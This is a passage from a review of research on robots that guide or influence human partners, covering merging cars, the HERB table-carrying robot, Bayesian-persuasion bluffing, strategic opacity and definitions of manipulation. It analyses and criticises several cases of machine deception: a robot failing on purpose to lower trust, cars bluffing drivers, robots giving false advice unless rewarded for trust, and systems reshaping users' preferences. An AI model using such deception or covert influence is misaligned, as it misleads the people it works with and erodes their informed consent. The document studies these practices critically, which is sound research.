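When the driver has no idea what the car will do, the influence cost is at its lowest and the trust cost is at its highest. The trust cost is almost as low for a car that drivers know to be pushy as for one they know to be polite. It therefore measures predictability, and it is calculated without any trust ratings.

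At each step, the planner generates 100 candidate sequences of five actions, predicts how the driver would respond to each, and favors those that best meet its objective. This takes about 0.11 seconds, so the car can plan while driving.

A separate limit covers the task itself, completing the merge without a collision. The planner adds a penalty of a billion to any candidate whose predicted task cost, plus a margin for risk, is above a threshold. Mun and colleagues call this a strict constraint, and it does rule out candidates over the threshold whenever at least one is not. But if all 100 candidates are over the threshold, they all receive the same penalty, so the penalty can't help the planner choose among them. The limit also depends on the car's prediction of what the driver will do, so it can't guarantee safety if the driver does something else.

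The version that combines influence and trust sets β to either 0 or 1 and can switch between encounters. The car switches to influence only when it has completed fewer than 60% of its last five merges or estimates φ at above 0.7. Once neither condition holds, it goes back to trust only. The car is therefore easy to read until people start taking advantage of it, then hard to read for a while. Mun and colleagues plan to replace this switching with a continuous adjustment.

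#### What drivers thought of it

In the simulator study of BAIT, each of the 30 drivers met the trust-only, combined and influence-only versions 20 times, in a balanced order. Their median ratings, out of 7, were:

| Version | Trusted it to behave safely | Comfortable | Tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Combined | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People trusted the combined version more than the influence-only one (p = 0.0128, against a cut-off of 0.0167 after correcting for three comparisons), but its median rating of 3 was still below the midpoint of the scale. They were also significantly less comfortable with it than with the trust-only version and found it harder to anticipate, with a median of 4 compared with 6 (p = 0.003).

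Drivers increasingly took advantage of the trust-only car over repeated encounters. The combined version held them back significantly more than the trust-only version did (p < 0.01) and did not differ significantly from the influence-only version (p = 0.811). Mun and colleagues call these last two equally effective, but a high p-value doesn't prove this, and they report no non-inferiority test like the one Nikolaidis and colleagues used for trust in HERB. In Mun and colleagues' simulations, the combined version held drivers back significantly less than the influence-only version, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

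Participants rated each version only once, so we know how they felt about the 20 encounters as a whole but not whether their trust fell each time the car switched to influence. This matters because the design is meant to give up some trust when necessary and rebuild it afterwards. Mun and colleagues also ran the combined version on a real electric vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver in ten successive encounters, but they report no ratings from that test.

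### Does lasting influence require unpredictability?

Mun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of being unpredictable from the effect of being assertive. They simulated a predictable car that drivers expected to push in. Drivers made about as much progress against this car as against the polite, predictable one (totals of about 1,963 and 1,958), but much less against the unpredictable one (1,534). They conclude that a car's influence depends on its predictability rather than on what drivers expect it to do.

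That conclusion follows almost inevitably from how the researchers programmed the simulated drivers. The drivers turned cautious when their entropy was above 0.75 and aggressive when it stayed below 0.70 for several steps. An entropy below 0.70 means a driver is more than about 81% sure either that the car will push in or that it will yield, and a driver who stayed that sure became aggressive in both cases. Some real drivers may respond aggressively to a car that always pushes in, but others would surely brake for it. The researchers did not test a predictable, assertive car on people.

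An earlier experiment did test something like this. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play an online game in which they drove towards an autonomous car from the opposite end of a one-lane bridge, 20 times each. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took, so they could earn more by forcing the other car back even when that car had the right of way. The researchers called this bullying.

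One group met a car that always backed off to avoid a collision. The other group met a car that followed a simple rule: if the person had bullied it in the last round, it punished them in the next by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds. To compute the punishment, Cooper and colleagues looked for the policy that

- earned the car as much as possible, assuming that the person gave their best response, while
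- keeping the person's earnings for the round at or below a cap, which they set at 2 cents.

In the simplified game, crossing first was worth about 12 cents to the person and crossing second about 10, so bullying the car gained them about 2 cents and then cost them at least 8. The car sounded its horn during the bullying and throughout the round in which it punished the person, so that people could connect the two.

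All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did so again. Of the 31 who bullied the punishing car, 14 never did it again (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that anything gained by barging through "was quickly lost in the next round". The punishing car kept its influence because people could predict it, even though their interests conflicted with the car's. Still, 17 people bullied it more than once, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment.

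People also didn't seem to find the punishing car unfair. In a survey afterwards, 85% of that group described its driving as fair, compared with 91% for the cautious car, a difference that was not significant. The researchers did not measure trust, which is different from fairness. The car was also enforcing a right-of-way rule that participants already accepted, whereas the cars in Sagheb and colleagues' studies slowed people down for no reason a driver could recognize. Tit-for-tat also requires the car to recognize a driver it has met before, and blocking a real bridge would punish everyone else in the queue.

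A car could also be open about its policy while leaving its next move uncertain. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, argue that relying on unpredictability can be criticized as "a form of strategic dishonesty". They instead use Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender announces in advance how often it will send a signal in each situation. In their example, an autonomous car and a human driver reach an intersection together. The autonomous car intends to go in 20% of these encounters and stop in the rest, and it can nudge forward as a signal. The driver will wait if they think there is at least a 40% chance that the autonomous car will go.

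If the car nudged only when it was going, drivers would wait 20% of the time. Peng and colleagues have it nudge every time it is going and also in about 22% of the cases when it is going to stop. A driver who knows this and reasons perfectly would conclude from a nudge that the chance of the car going is 53%. But the driver may not fully trust the signal, so the model takes a weighted average of that figure and the driver's original 20%, with trust θ as the weight:

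belief after the nudge = (1 − θ) · 0.20 + θ · 0.53

With θ = 0.6, this comes to 40%, just enough to make the driver wait. Drivers now wait in about 38% of encounters. If θ is below 0.25, no signal can persuade the driver to wait, because the average would stay below 40% even if a nudge meant "go" with certainty.

The calculation also shows that, under this open policy, nearly half of all nudges are bluffs by a car that is about to stop. If drivers trusted the car completely, it could bluff in 37.5% of the cases when it was going to stop, and they would wait half the time. More trust lets the car mislead people more often. Peng and colleagues keep trust fixed, so their model leaves out how a driver might feel after stopping for repeated bluffs. They tested the method only on simulated drivers who knew the policy and followed the formula. Real drivers would know about the bluffing only if they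 had read the announcement.

All these cars face someone who loses by giving way. When a person and a robot share the same reward, hiding the robot's intentions no longer helps. A person who can predict the robot's next move can choose the response that earns them both the most, so for any given robot policy, better information can't lower their expected reward.

But this works only if the person knows that the reward is shared. HERB's partners couldn't know that Goal A was worth more, and some learned to wait the robot out. A less predictable HERB might have made waiting less attractive, but it would not have corrected the misunderstanding.

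People in the experiments with HERB carried the table at most four times, which is too few to show whether guidance fades over dozens of encounters when the person and the robot both benefit. The driving studies can't answer that question, because their participants had good reason to resist the car however well they understood it. Someone who knows that HERB's sensor has to face the door gains nothing by predicting and countering its moves, so they have no more reason to resist on the thirtieth trip than on the first.

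## Guiding openly, by words and minimal advice

HERB could simply tell its partner about the sensor. Nikolaidis and colleagues extended the table-carrying planner so that the robot can speak as well as turn the table. They tested two kinds of remark. A command asks the person to do something, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A "state-conveying action" tells the person something about the reason for the robot's choice. In the first study, this was "I think I know the best way of doing the task". The researchers wrote the sentences, and the planner decided only whether and when to use them. No version of the robot could use both kinds.

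### Choosing between turning and talking

The model for commands adds a second hidden trait, compliance (c), the probability that a person switches after a command. Someone might ignore a push but respond to a command, so the robot estimates compliance separately from adaptability (α). It also records whether its last action was a command, because after any other action the person switches with probability α. The robot updates its belief as before, but the belief now covers both traits. When the person refuses a command, the robot multiplies the probability of each value of c by 1 − c.

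Suppose that the person has refused once and the mean of the robot's belief about α has fallen to 0.25, while the mean for c is 0.8 (an invented figure). The goals are worth 20 and 15, the discount factor is 0.9, and the simplifications are those of the earlier worked example. The robot's options are then worth

- 15 for yielding now,
- 0.9 × (15 + 5 × 0.25) ≈ 14.6 for pushing once more, and
- 0.9 × (15 + 5 × 0.8) = 17.1 for giving a command.

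At this point, a robot that can speak would ask before giving way, instead of yielding immediately as a silent one would. If the person refuses both the push and the command, the robot still does what they want.

In the model, a state-conveying action can change the person's adaptability, α, without telling them which way to turn. To learn by how much, Nikolaidis and colleagues had about 40 people carry the table with the robot twice. The robot was silent the first time. The second time, it began with its remark and aimed for the goal opposite the one they had just reached. Most people became fully adaptable, though some who had refused to adapt in the first round refused again. No comparison group repeated the task without the remark, so some of the change may have come from practice.

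### What people did when HERB spoke

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept data from 151 after applying the same exclusions as in the first table study. They later tested two other remarks on 52 new people each.

| What HERB could say | Share who switched to Goal A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
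| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| A command to turn the table the other way | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than silence (p < 0.001) and the remark "I think I know the best way" (p = 0.003). That remark did not differ significantly from silence, and sounding more certain made no significant difference either.

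Participants' comments suggest why claiming to know best did not work better. One wondered whether HERB "was programmed to oppose me", and another wrote that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it". In the 2017 thesis, Nikolaidis concluded that robots should be careful about explaining their actions to people. But a robot that says "I know the best way" gives no reason for its actions and expects people to take its word for it.

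The journal version, published in 2018, added the remark about the camera, which gives a reason. Significantly more people switched after this remark than after "I think I know the best way" (p = 0.024). The evidence is not strong, because the researchers reused the earlier group for comparison, and the p-value would have been about 0.056 if one fewer person had switched. Still, the result shows that people's doubts about the vague claim don't extend to reasons in general.

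It also weakens the claim that commands work best. Only three of the 52 people whose robot could mention its camera failed to switch. The researchers didn't compare this group with the command group, but a gap of three people could easily be due to chance.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Trust in the commanding robot was equivalent to trust in the silent one, in that the data ruled out a difference of half a point or more on the five-point scale. The same test did not establish equivalence for the robot that said "I think I know the best way". Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that this version failed to retain trust, but the test only failed to rule out a difference that large. Trust seemed higher with the concrete reason than with the vague claim, but not significantly (p = 0.095). Also, some people in every speaking group never heard HERB speak, because they switched after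 the first disagreement.

A command and a reason can lead people to the same choice, but people learn different things from them. After a command, people had to guess its purpose. One correctly wrote that HERB "wanted to see the doorway", while another thought the reason was that the person could move more easily than the robot. A participant who was told about the camera wrote that they had preferred the other way "before knowing that the robot had a forward facing camera". That person could choose Goal A next time without guidance, although the study didn't test this.

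Speech has practical drawbacks too. Nikolaidis notes that factories are often too noisy for it, that people crossing a street coordinate faster without speaking, and that someone has to write a sentence for each action unless the robot understands the task. People may also expect a talking robot to be more physically capable than it is, and lose trust when it falls short. If the same person will carry many tables with the robot, it may be better for the robot to go along with their way and let them see it miss the door.

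### Advice only when the person blocks the task

*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that adapts to the person as far as it can and asks them to change only when they keep blocking its task. The person has their own task, which the robot doesn't know. The advice serves the robot's task, so it counts as guidance only if that task is good for the team or the person.

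In their small example, a person and a robot arm take turns placing or removing blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. The robot has to keep returning to layouts in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells share a side. The person wants to fill a diagonal.

Before they start, a program analyses the possible sequences of moves and produces a set of rules for each side. The rules can include

- unsafe actions, which a player must never take,
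- actions that a player may take only a finite number of times, and
- groups of helpful actions, from which a player must keep choosing now and then if the situation keeps coming up.

The person's rules permit every course of play that achieves the robot's task, so they are as loose as the task allows. If the person and the robot both follow their rules, the robot is certain to achieve its task.

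During play, the robot chooses at random among the moves its own rules allow, so if one approach fails, it can try another when the same position returns. It always warns the person when an unsafe action is available. It also tracks how often the person breaks the other rules and gives advice only while that rate is above a threshold.

Seven layouts complete the robot's task: the middle cells of the four sides, the four corners, the four corners plus the centre, and the centre with any three corners. Suppose the robot starts on the middle cells while the person fills a diagonal. Their blocks are next to each other, and a robot that kept to its first plan would be stuck. But the diagonal already fills two corners and the centre, so this robot can remove its own blocks and add a third corner. Both tasks succeed, and unless the threshold is very low, the robot doesn't need to ask for anything.

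Suppose the person keeps a block in the centre that spoils whatever the robot builds, and removing it is one of the helpful actions. In an invented run, the person passes up the chance to remove it on two of the first 20 turns, a rate of 10%. Because this is above a threshold of 7%, the robot displays a request to remove the block. If the person then breaks no more rules, the rate drops below 7% after nine more turns and the requests stop.

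Gitelson and colleagues tested the method in the soup-making game *Overcooked*, with thresholds from 0 to 10% and a program standing in for the human cook. They ran each setting ten times, ending each run when the cooks had delivered ten soups or made 500 moves.

- When both cooks wanted soups with three onions, the robot never gave advice, and every soup suited both.
- When the robot wanted at least two onions and the other cook at most two, a soup with exactly two suited both. The other cook always got a suitable soup. The robot did so more than 70% of the time even with a high threshold, and frequent advice raised the share that suited both to as much as 95%.
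- When the robot wanted three onions and the other cook two, no soup could suit both. With a threshold of 7%, they ended up taking turns, and each got what they wanted about half the time. A higher threshold favoured the other cook.

The threshold therefore determines how much each side gives up, and a designer has to set it without knowing what the person wants. Gitelson and colleagues also demonstrated the block task on a real robot arm with a person placing the blocks, but they report no participant study or trust ratings.

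The guarantee holds only if the person eventually follows the advice, and the robot tells them to remove a block without explaining why. HERB's partners readily followed commands, but they had to give up only their preferred way of carrying a table. Someone building a diagonal may have to give up the diagonal itself.

### When hiding something helps the team

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) argue in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a robot can sometimes serve a team better by not revealing what it can do. In their setup, a person and a robot share a reward, but the person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused". The robot is fully opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it in both cases, whatever the person does. It is rationally opaque if this holds only when the person acts optimally.

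In their example, the person and robot start together at 0.6 on a line from 0 to 2 and have five steps. Ending at 0 earns 1 point, and ending at 2 earns 2. At each step, the person can move the pair by 0.2 in either direction or leave it where it is. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, while a confused one can only add 0.1 to the left. The person starts out 20% sure that the robot is capable.

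If the person knew the robot was capable, the two would move right together and reach the 2 points just in time. But in the solution that Sagheb and colleagues compute, capable and confused robots alike move left and take the single point. The person ends up certain that the robot is confused, even when it isn't.

This depends on the person learning slowly. Only a capable robot can move right, so one such move should settle the question. Suppose that the person moves right at the first step and the robot does too if it can. Someone who immediately understood the result could continue to 2 with a capable robot, or turn back with a confused one and still reach 0. That would earn 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, which beats the certain 1. The person in the example updates more gradually. (In a variant that starts at 1.0, the capable robot reveals itself if the person moves right, yet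 their belief that it is capable reaches only 0.4.)

The length of the interaction also matters. With four steps instead of five, even a capable robot could not reach 2, so a quick learner would gain nothing from knowing that the robot was capable. In wider simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opacity was optimal more often when interactions were short or people learned slowly. When there was more time, transparency was usually better.

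They then tested opaque and transparent robots on people. The transparent robot was designed to give up some of the team's reward in return for a bonus for taking revealing actions. Thirty people shared control of a simulated car online for three steps at a time, and 13 others built towers with a robot arm. Both groups scored higher with the opaque robot, and neither clearly preferred either robot. In the tower task, people correctly identified whether the arm was capable in 75% of trials with the transparent robot and 48% with the opaque one, which is no better than guessing.

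The scoring of the tower task favoured opacity. The pair gained 0.5 points when they picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each taller block added only 0.1. A mismatch instead of a match therefore lost them as much as ten taller blocks would add, and a tower had only six blocks. The opaque robot picked the same blocks whether it was capable or not, which probably made it easier to match. It hid only its ability, whereas the cars that keep drivers guessing hide their next move. As in the drone study, the statistical tests treated repeated trials by the same person as independent.

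Better information still can't hurt a team with a shared reward if providing it takes nothing away from the task. The transparent robot had to change its movements because it had no other way to inform the person. If it could say "I can only lift the small blocks", much of the case for opacity would disappear. Sagheb and colleagues also measured preference rather than trust, and nobody in their studies had to rely later on a robot whose abilities they had misjudged.

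### Trust from a responsive robot

A robot can also raise trust through how it talks, without revealing much about itself. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) report a pilot study in which 29 people worked with a small talking robot to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot and where it was. For the first puzzle, the talking robot knew the culprit but could answer only yes-or-no questions. For the second, it didn't know where the missing robot was and could only help people reason.

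A neutral version of the robot answered questions and checked in briefly after silences. A responsive version also offered help when people seemed stuck, encouraged them, acknowledged frustration and talked about what "we" could do. People reported much more trust in the responsive robot than in the neutral one, with averages of 67 and 39 out of 100 on one scale (p = 0.004) and 77 and 59 on another (p = 0.022). Overall task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

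These figures exclude five people whose speech the robot mostly failed to recognise. With everyone included, the estimated advantage in trust shrank to about 7 points on each scale, and the plausible range included zero. Assignment to groups was also only partly random, because some people didn't turn up and the researchers gave their slots to others.

The higher trust may have been justified. The responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one. In the puzzle that required the robot's help, 9 of 14 people found the culprit with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one (p = 0.10). The sample is too small to tell whether the responsive robot improved people's results. But people's trust in the robot had little to do with how well they did, and it was higher when the robot expressed more empathy. A designer could therefore raise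 trust with sympathetic remarks that don't help people judge whether to follow the robot's advice.

### What openness costs

HERB's speaking caused at most a short delay, and more people reached the better goal. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the drawbacks of speaking depend on when the robot speaks. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) reports that people trusted an agent more when it sent well-timed messages than when it sent none, but that constant messages interrupted the work and added steps.

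In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 people gave instructions to robots that either confirmed what they had understood or acted without confirming. When the robot had understood correctly, people found silent action the least effortful. When it hadn't, they had to notice the mistake and correct it. In tasks where errors had serious consequences, people valued the confirmation despite the extra effort. These robots were following instructions rather than guiding people, but a guiding robot faces a similar choice because it too may be wrong about what to do.

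Openness therefore seems to hurt the team most when time is short, when the robot can communicate only through its movements, or when it keeps telling people what they already know. The table-carrying study found that a robot that gave brief, concrete reasons was no less effective than one that guided silently. It is less certain whether such reasons also increase trust, and none of these studies tested whether people who heard them later made better choices without the robot.

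## Whose better outcome, and with whose consent

HERB's remark about its camera explains why the robot works better under Goal A, but it doesn't show whether the person is better off. In the table experiments, the researchers had already decided that when they wrote the team reward.

### Who sets the objective

Participants in the table study did not help decide how much each goal was worth, and they earned the same fee whichever one they reached. In the joystick study, more than half of the people in the guided group ended up steering towards a bottle that was no better than their own, so a robot's success in guiding people doesn't show that it was right about the goal.

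In the driving studies, the car's reward openly conflicted with the driver's score. A shared team reward can hide the same kind of conflict, because it encodes the designers' view of the task as if both partners shared it.

The harm from a mistaken objective depends on the partner. In the earlier worked example, Goal A pays 10, Goal B pays 6, the discount factor is 0.88, and HERB tries at most twice before giving way. Suppose that HERB is sometimes wrong, and that Goal A is really worth only 2 to this person because turning that way hurts a bad shoulder. Complying at once would earn 6 in every case. Guiding earns the following:

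| | Partner always switches (α = 1) | Partner never switches (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| HERB is right (Goal A is worth 10) | 8.8, a gain of 2.8 | 4.6, a loss of 1.4 |
| HERB is wrong (Goal A is worth 2) | 1.8, a loss of 4.2 | 4.6, a loss of 1.4 |

Guidance does the most harm when the robot is wrong and the person is adaptable, because someone who refuses loses only time. With a partner who is sure to switch, guiding is worthwhile only if HERB is right more than 60% of the time. If half of all partners never switch, HERB has to be right roughly 79% of the time to make up for the delays.

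In Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiments, people who started out with more trust in the robot, HERB, and less confidence in themselves were the most likely to switch, so a mistaken robot would also harm them most.

A planner could reduce this risk by treating a refusal as evidence about the goal as well as about the person. Suppose HERB is 80% sure that Goal A is better, and that people refuse half the time when it is better and nine times in ten when it isn't. One refusal lowers HERB's confidence to 69%, and a second lowers it to 55%. At that point another try isn't worth making, even with a partner who is certain to switch. (This only works if people refuse because of what they know about the outcome, and not out of habit.)

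### Adopting the person's priorities

A robot can go further and adopt the person's priorities as its own. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested this with a simulated search for threats in a town. At each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robot adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. Using the armoured robot took extra time, while going without it risked injury. The reward was

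R = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost)

where w is the weight a person puts on health. Nobody can be mistaken about w in the way that they can be mistaken about where a sensor points.

The adviser started with a uniform belief about the person's w and updated it after each choice. In its model, people follow a recommendation with probability t + (1 − t) · q, where t is their trust and q is the chance that they would have chosen that action anyway. In an invented example, t is 0.5 and the adviser recommends going in without protection. A person who cares mostly about health would choose this 10% of the time on their own, and one who cares mostly about time would choose it 80% of the time. If the adviser thinks both kinds are equally likely and the person ignores the advice, the probability that they care mostly about health rises from 50% to 82%. If they follow it, that probability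 falls only to 38%, because they may have followed out of trust.

Twelve engineering students completed one mission with each of three advisers. The first assumed that everyone shared its priorities. The second learned each student's priorities and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still pursued its own. The third learned each student's priorities and pursued those.

On Muir's trust questionnaire, people rated the third adviser higher than the first (p = 0.001) and the second (p = 0.014). They also agreed with its recommendations more often (p = 0.003 and p = 0.009). Some of the extra agreement is to be expected, because an adviser that shares someone's priorities will tend to recommend what they already planned to do. The trust result comes from only 12 people, but the 2024 user study of value alignment mentioned earlier compared the same three strategies and found the same pattern.

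Giving the robot the person's priorities also removes one incentive for it to give false advice. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, the robot gave false advice unless its reward included a bonus for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues report that their model needs no such bonus as long as the robot and the person have the same values. Their model also assumes that people who ignore the advice decide for themselves rather than do the opposite.

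This adviser could still guide the person, even toward something they didn't expect, because it had information about the sites that they lacked. It deferred to the person on how much health and time matter and based its advice on where the threats were likely to be. HERB could divide the question in the same way, because it knows more than its partner about its own sensor and less about the shoulder. But a robot shouldn't defer to priorities that put someone else at risk, such as those of a worker who cares little about a colleague's safety.

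### When guidance changes what people want

Learning someone's priorities is harder if the robot's own actions change them. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) makes the strong claim that any change in behaviour caused by a robot creates new preferences. The table experiments can't settle this, because the people who switched to Goal A and later chose it again may have come to prefer it or may just have expected HERB to insist on it again.

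Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event may be good under one θ and bad under another, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would rate the first exposure −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so any system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. If it counts only Bob's final opinion, a single exposure is enough, because once converted, he also approves of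 having been converted.

A person's approval afterwards is not a sufficient test, because the robot's influence may have produced it. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Suppose a kitchen robot gradually takes over the cooking from an older man who used to enjoy it. After six months he no longer misses it and gives the robot the highest rating. We can't tell from his rating whether the robot relieved him of a chore or took away something he valued.

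Relying on his original preferences has its own problems. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

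| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's ratings at each moment | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| The final person's rating of everything | Ignores what they wanted before |
| The original person's rating of everything | Can lock in old preferences, or make the later person miserable |
| The ratings they would have given had the system done nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
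| Ratings at each moment, without changing how preferences develop | Often leaves the system little it may do |
| The immediate rating only | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can achieve |
| The rating of one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version |
| An outcome that no version of the person finds worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They call the condition in the last row "unambiguous desirability". A policy π meets it if its expected total reward under every reachable θ is at least as high as the reward for doing nothing. Taken literally, this would stop HERB from leading an uninformed partner to Goal A, because beliefs are part of θ and a partner who knows nothing about the sensor expects Goal B to be better. A version of the person who is wrong about the facts could therefore veto the policy. Overruling a factual mistake seems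 reasonable, but then the designer is again deciding which version of the person counts.

The mathematics isn't enough to make that decision. A robot coach that gets a reluctant person to exercise until they love it could have the same reward numbers as the example of Bob's conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the model can make the influence seem desirable.

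Simply changing how far ahead the robot plans doesn't help either. A robot that plans further ahead has more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from it. But one that looks only at the next step may choose something like clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later.

### Testing for manipulation

If approval can't show whether influence was legitimate, designers need to examine the influence itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features:

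- **Incentive:** the system earns more reward by changing what people do, believe or want.
- **Intent:** its behaviour fits a process of reasoning or planning about how that change serves its objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off overall without the action.

Intent is difficult to establish for many AI systems because nobody can easily inspect their model of the world. It is much easier to establish for the robots in the table-carrying and table-clearing studies, because their designers wrote down both the reward and the model of the person. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends an action if it took that action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. HERB's pushing, the bottles-first order and the deliberate failures all meet that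 definition when the planner selects them. There is also an incentive for all three, so we have to distinguish them by covertness and harm.

| | What the person knows | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leading with the table | That HERB wants to turn the other way, but perhaps not why, or that it will give in | Lost time, and a worse result if HERB is wrong |
| Moving the bottles first | Every action, but not that the robot chose the order to build trust | None if the robot is reliable, over-trust if it isn't |
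| Failing on purpose | Nothing useful, since the plan works only if the failure looks real | A false belief and needless work, against a glass saved |

Carroll and colleagues argue that when someone knows about an influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. HERB's pushing could be either. A partner who decides that the robot probably has a good reason is persuaded, but one who gives in only because the table won't move is mildly coerced. That coercion would end if the partner refused once or twice more, whereas the robot that never gave way left people only one way to finish.

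Moving the bottles first is harder to judge. The robot shows people something true, but true information can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. Success with a sealed bottle is weak evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. The robot could fix this by saying, "I'm starting with the bottles so that you can see how I do." If people then left the glass to it just as often, hiding the purpose would have made no difference, but nobody has tested this.

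Deliberate failure would not work after such an announcement. It is deception because the robot acts to make people believe something about its ability that is false according to its own model. Carroll and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation doesn't have to leave the victim worse off overall. Saving the glass is a reason to use the trick, but the trick is still dishonest.

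Some definitions of manipulation would miss this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. The clumsy robot hides its method and its immediate aim of lowering the person's trust. Its final objective isn't hidden, because the person also wants an unbroken glass and a good team score. Read narrowly, the definition would therefore exclude the robot's policy, the most deceptive of the three. It would clearly include a car that secretly earns points for slowing drivers.

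*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The robot that never gave way did not hide which way it was trying to turn, yet it left people no choice.

### Robotic nudges and paternalism

Some gentler kinds of robot influence are nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing incentives, a standard definition that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) takes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The best-known example is automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, which raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, though they could still opt out.

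*Quantified-Self 2.0* (2016) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's condition for a nudge, that choices must not be "blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened". The robot that holds out a mug so that the comfortable grip is also the useful one is nudging, and the robot that moves the bottles first arguably is too. HERB is not nudging, because the table doesn't move until either the person or the robot gives way.

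The best argument for robotic nudges is that a robot often has no neutral option. It has to hold a mug one way or another and reach for one object first. If one arrangement helps people and leaves them free to do otherwise, choosing a worse one at random doesn't make them any freer. *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021) explored a more ambitious use. It used online videos of social robots to study whether the order of a robot's actions can subtly affect how altruistically people behave.

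The lack of a neutral option justifies choosing some arrangement, but it doesn't settle whose aims that arrangement should serve. Nearly everyone wants a comfortable grip, but people may never have agreed to be made more altruistic. Many nudges also work because people don't stop to think. New employees stay in a pension plan partly because leaving takes effort, so a high participation rate doesn't show that they considered the plan and agreed to it.

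The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism in 1972 as limiting people's liberty or autonomy for what someone presumes is their own good. Thaler and Sunstein reply that nudges are a "libertarian" form of paternalism, because people can still choose otherwise. That reply is weaker for someone who depends on the robot. A person who can't reach the shelf can choose only from what the robot brings, so if it never brings the biscuits, they can't choose them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about search engines and other recommender systems, which can have coercive power over people who see only the options the system shows them.

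Ghosh and Liedo (2024) raise this objection on behalf of disabled people. They describe "technoableism", designers' assumption that disability is a problem for technology to fix, and argue that it often produces machines that don't meet people's needs. They plan a checklist to make designers ask how and why they make each decision. With the roboticist Laurel Riek, they returned to paternalism, autonomy and care in a paper on disability justice, according to the *Schedule* of the 2026 HRI conference on human-robot interaction.

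Their objection applies to designers who decide alone what is good for someone, so it doesn't rule out guidance that the person has asked for. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. Using both answers is safer than using either alone, since a robot can shape the second answer but not one given before the person met it. The answers may still conflict. In another of the 2024 paper's examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some anyway. A robot in that position has to either override what she wants now or make her earlier instruction pointless.

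*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, where users choose a robot's settings, from adaptation, where the robot changes its own behaviour. It argues that who controls the changes affects people's autonomy, the robot's transparency and the scope for manipulation. HERB's estimate of a person's adaptability belongs to the second kind. The robot can use it to judge when to stop pushing someone, but also to identify whom it can push successfully. A setting such as "suggest your way once, then follow mine" would let the user decide when the robot stops pushing.

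Settings take time and some technical confidence that not everyone has. Andriella and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which the robot learns by itself but people guide or check its learning at key points. HERB might ask, "You turned my way last time. Should I start that way from now on?" Asking would interrupt the work, and people's answers may be inconsistent or change over time.

If physical robots are more persuasive than screens, consent matters more for robots. Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare research in which people followed a physical robot's instructions more than a tablet's, and trusted the robot more. They also cite studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart or a smart speaker, so a physical body doesn't reliably increase trust.

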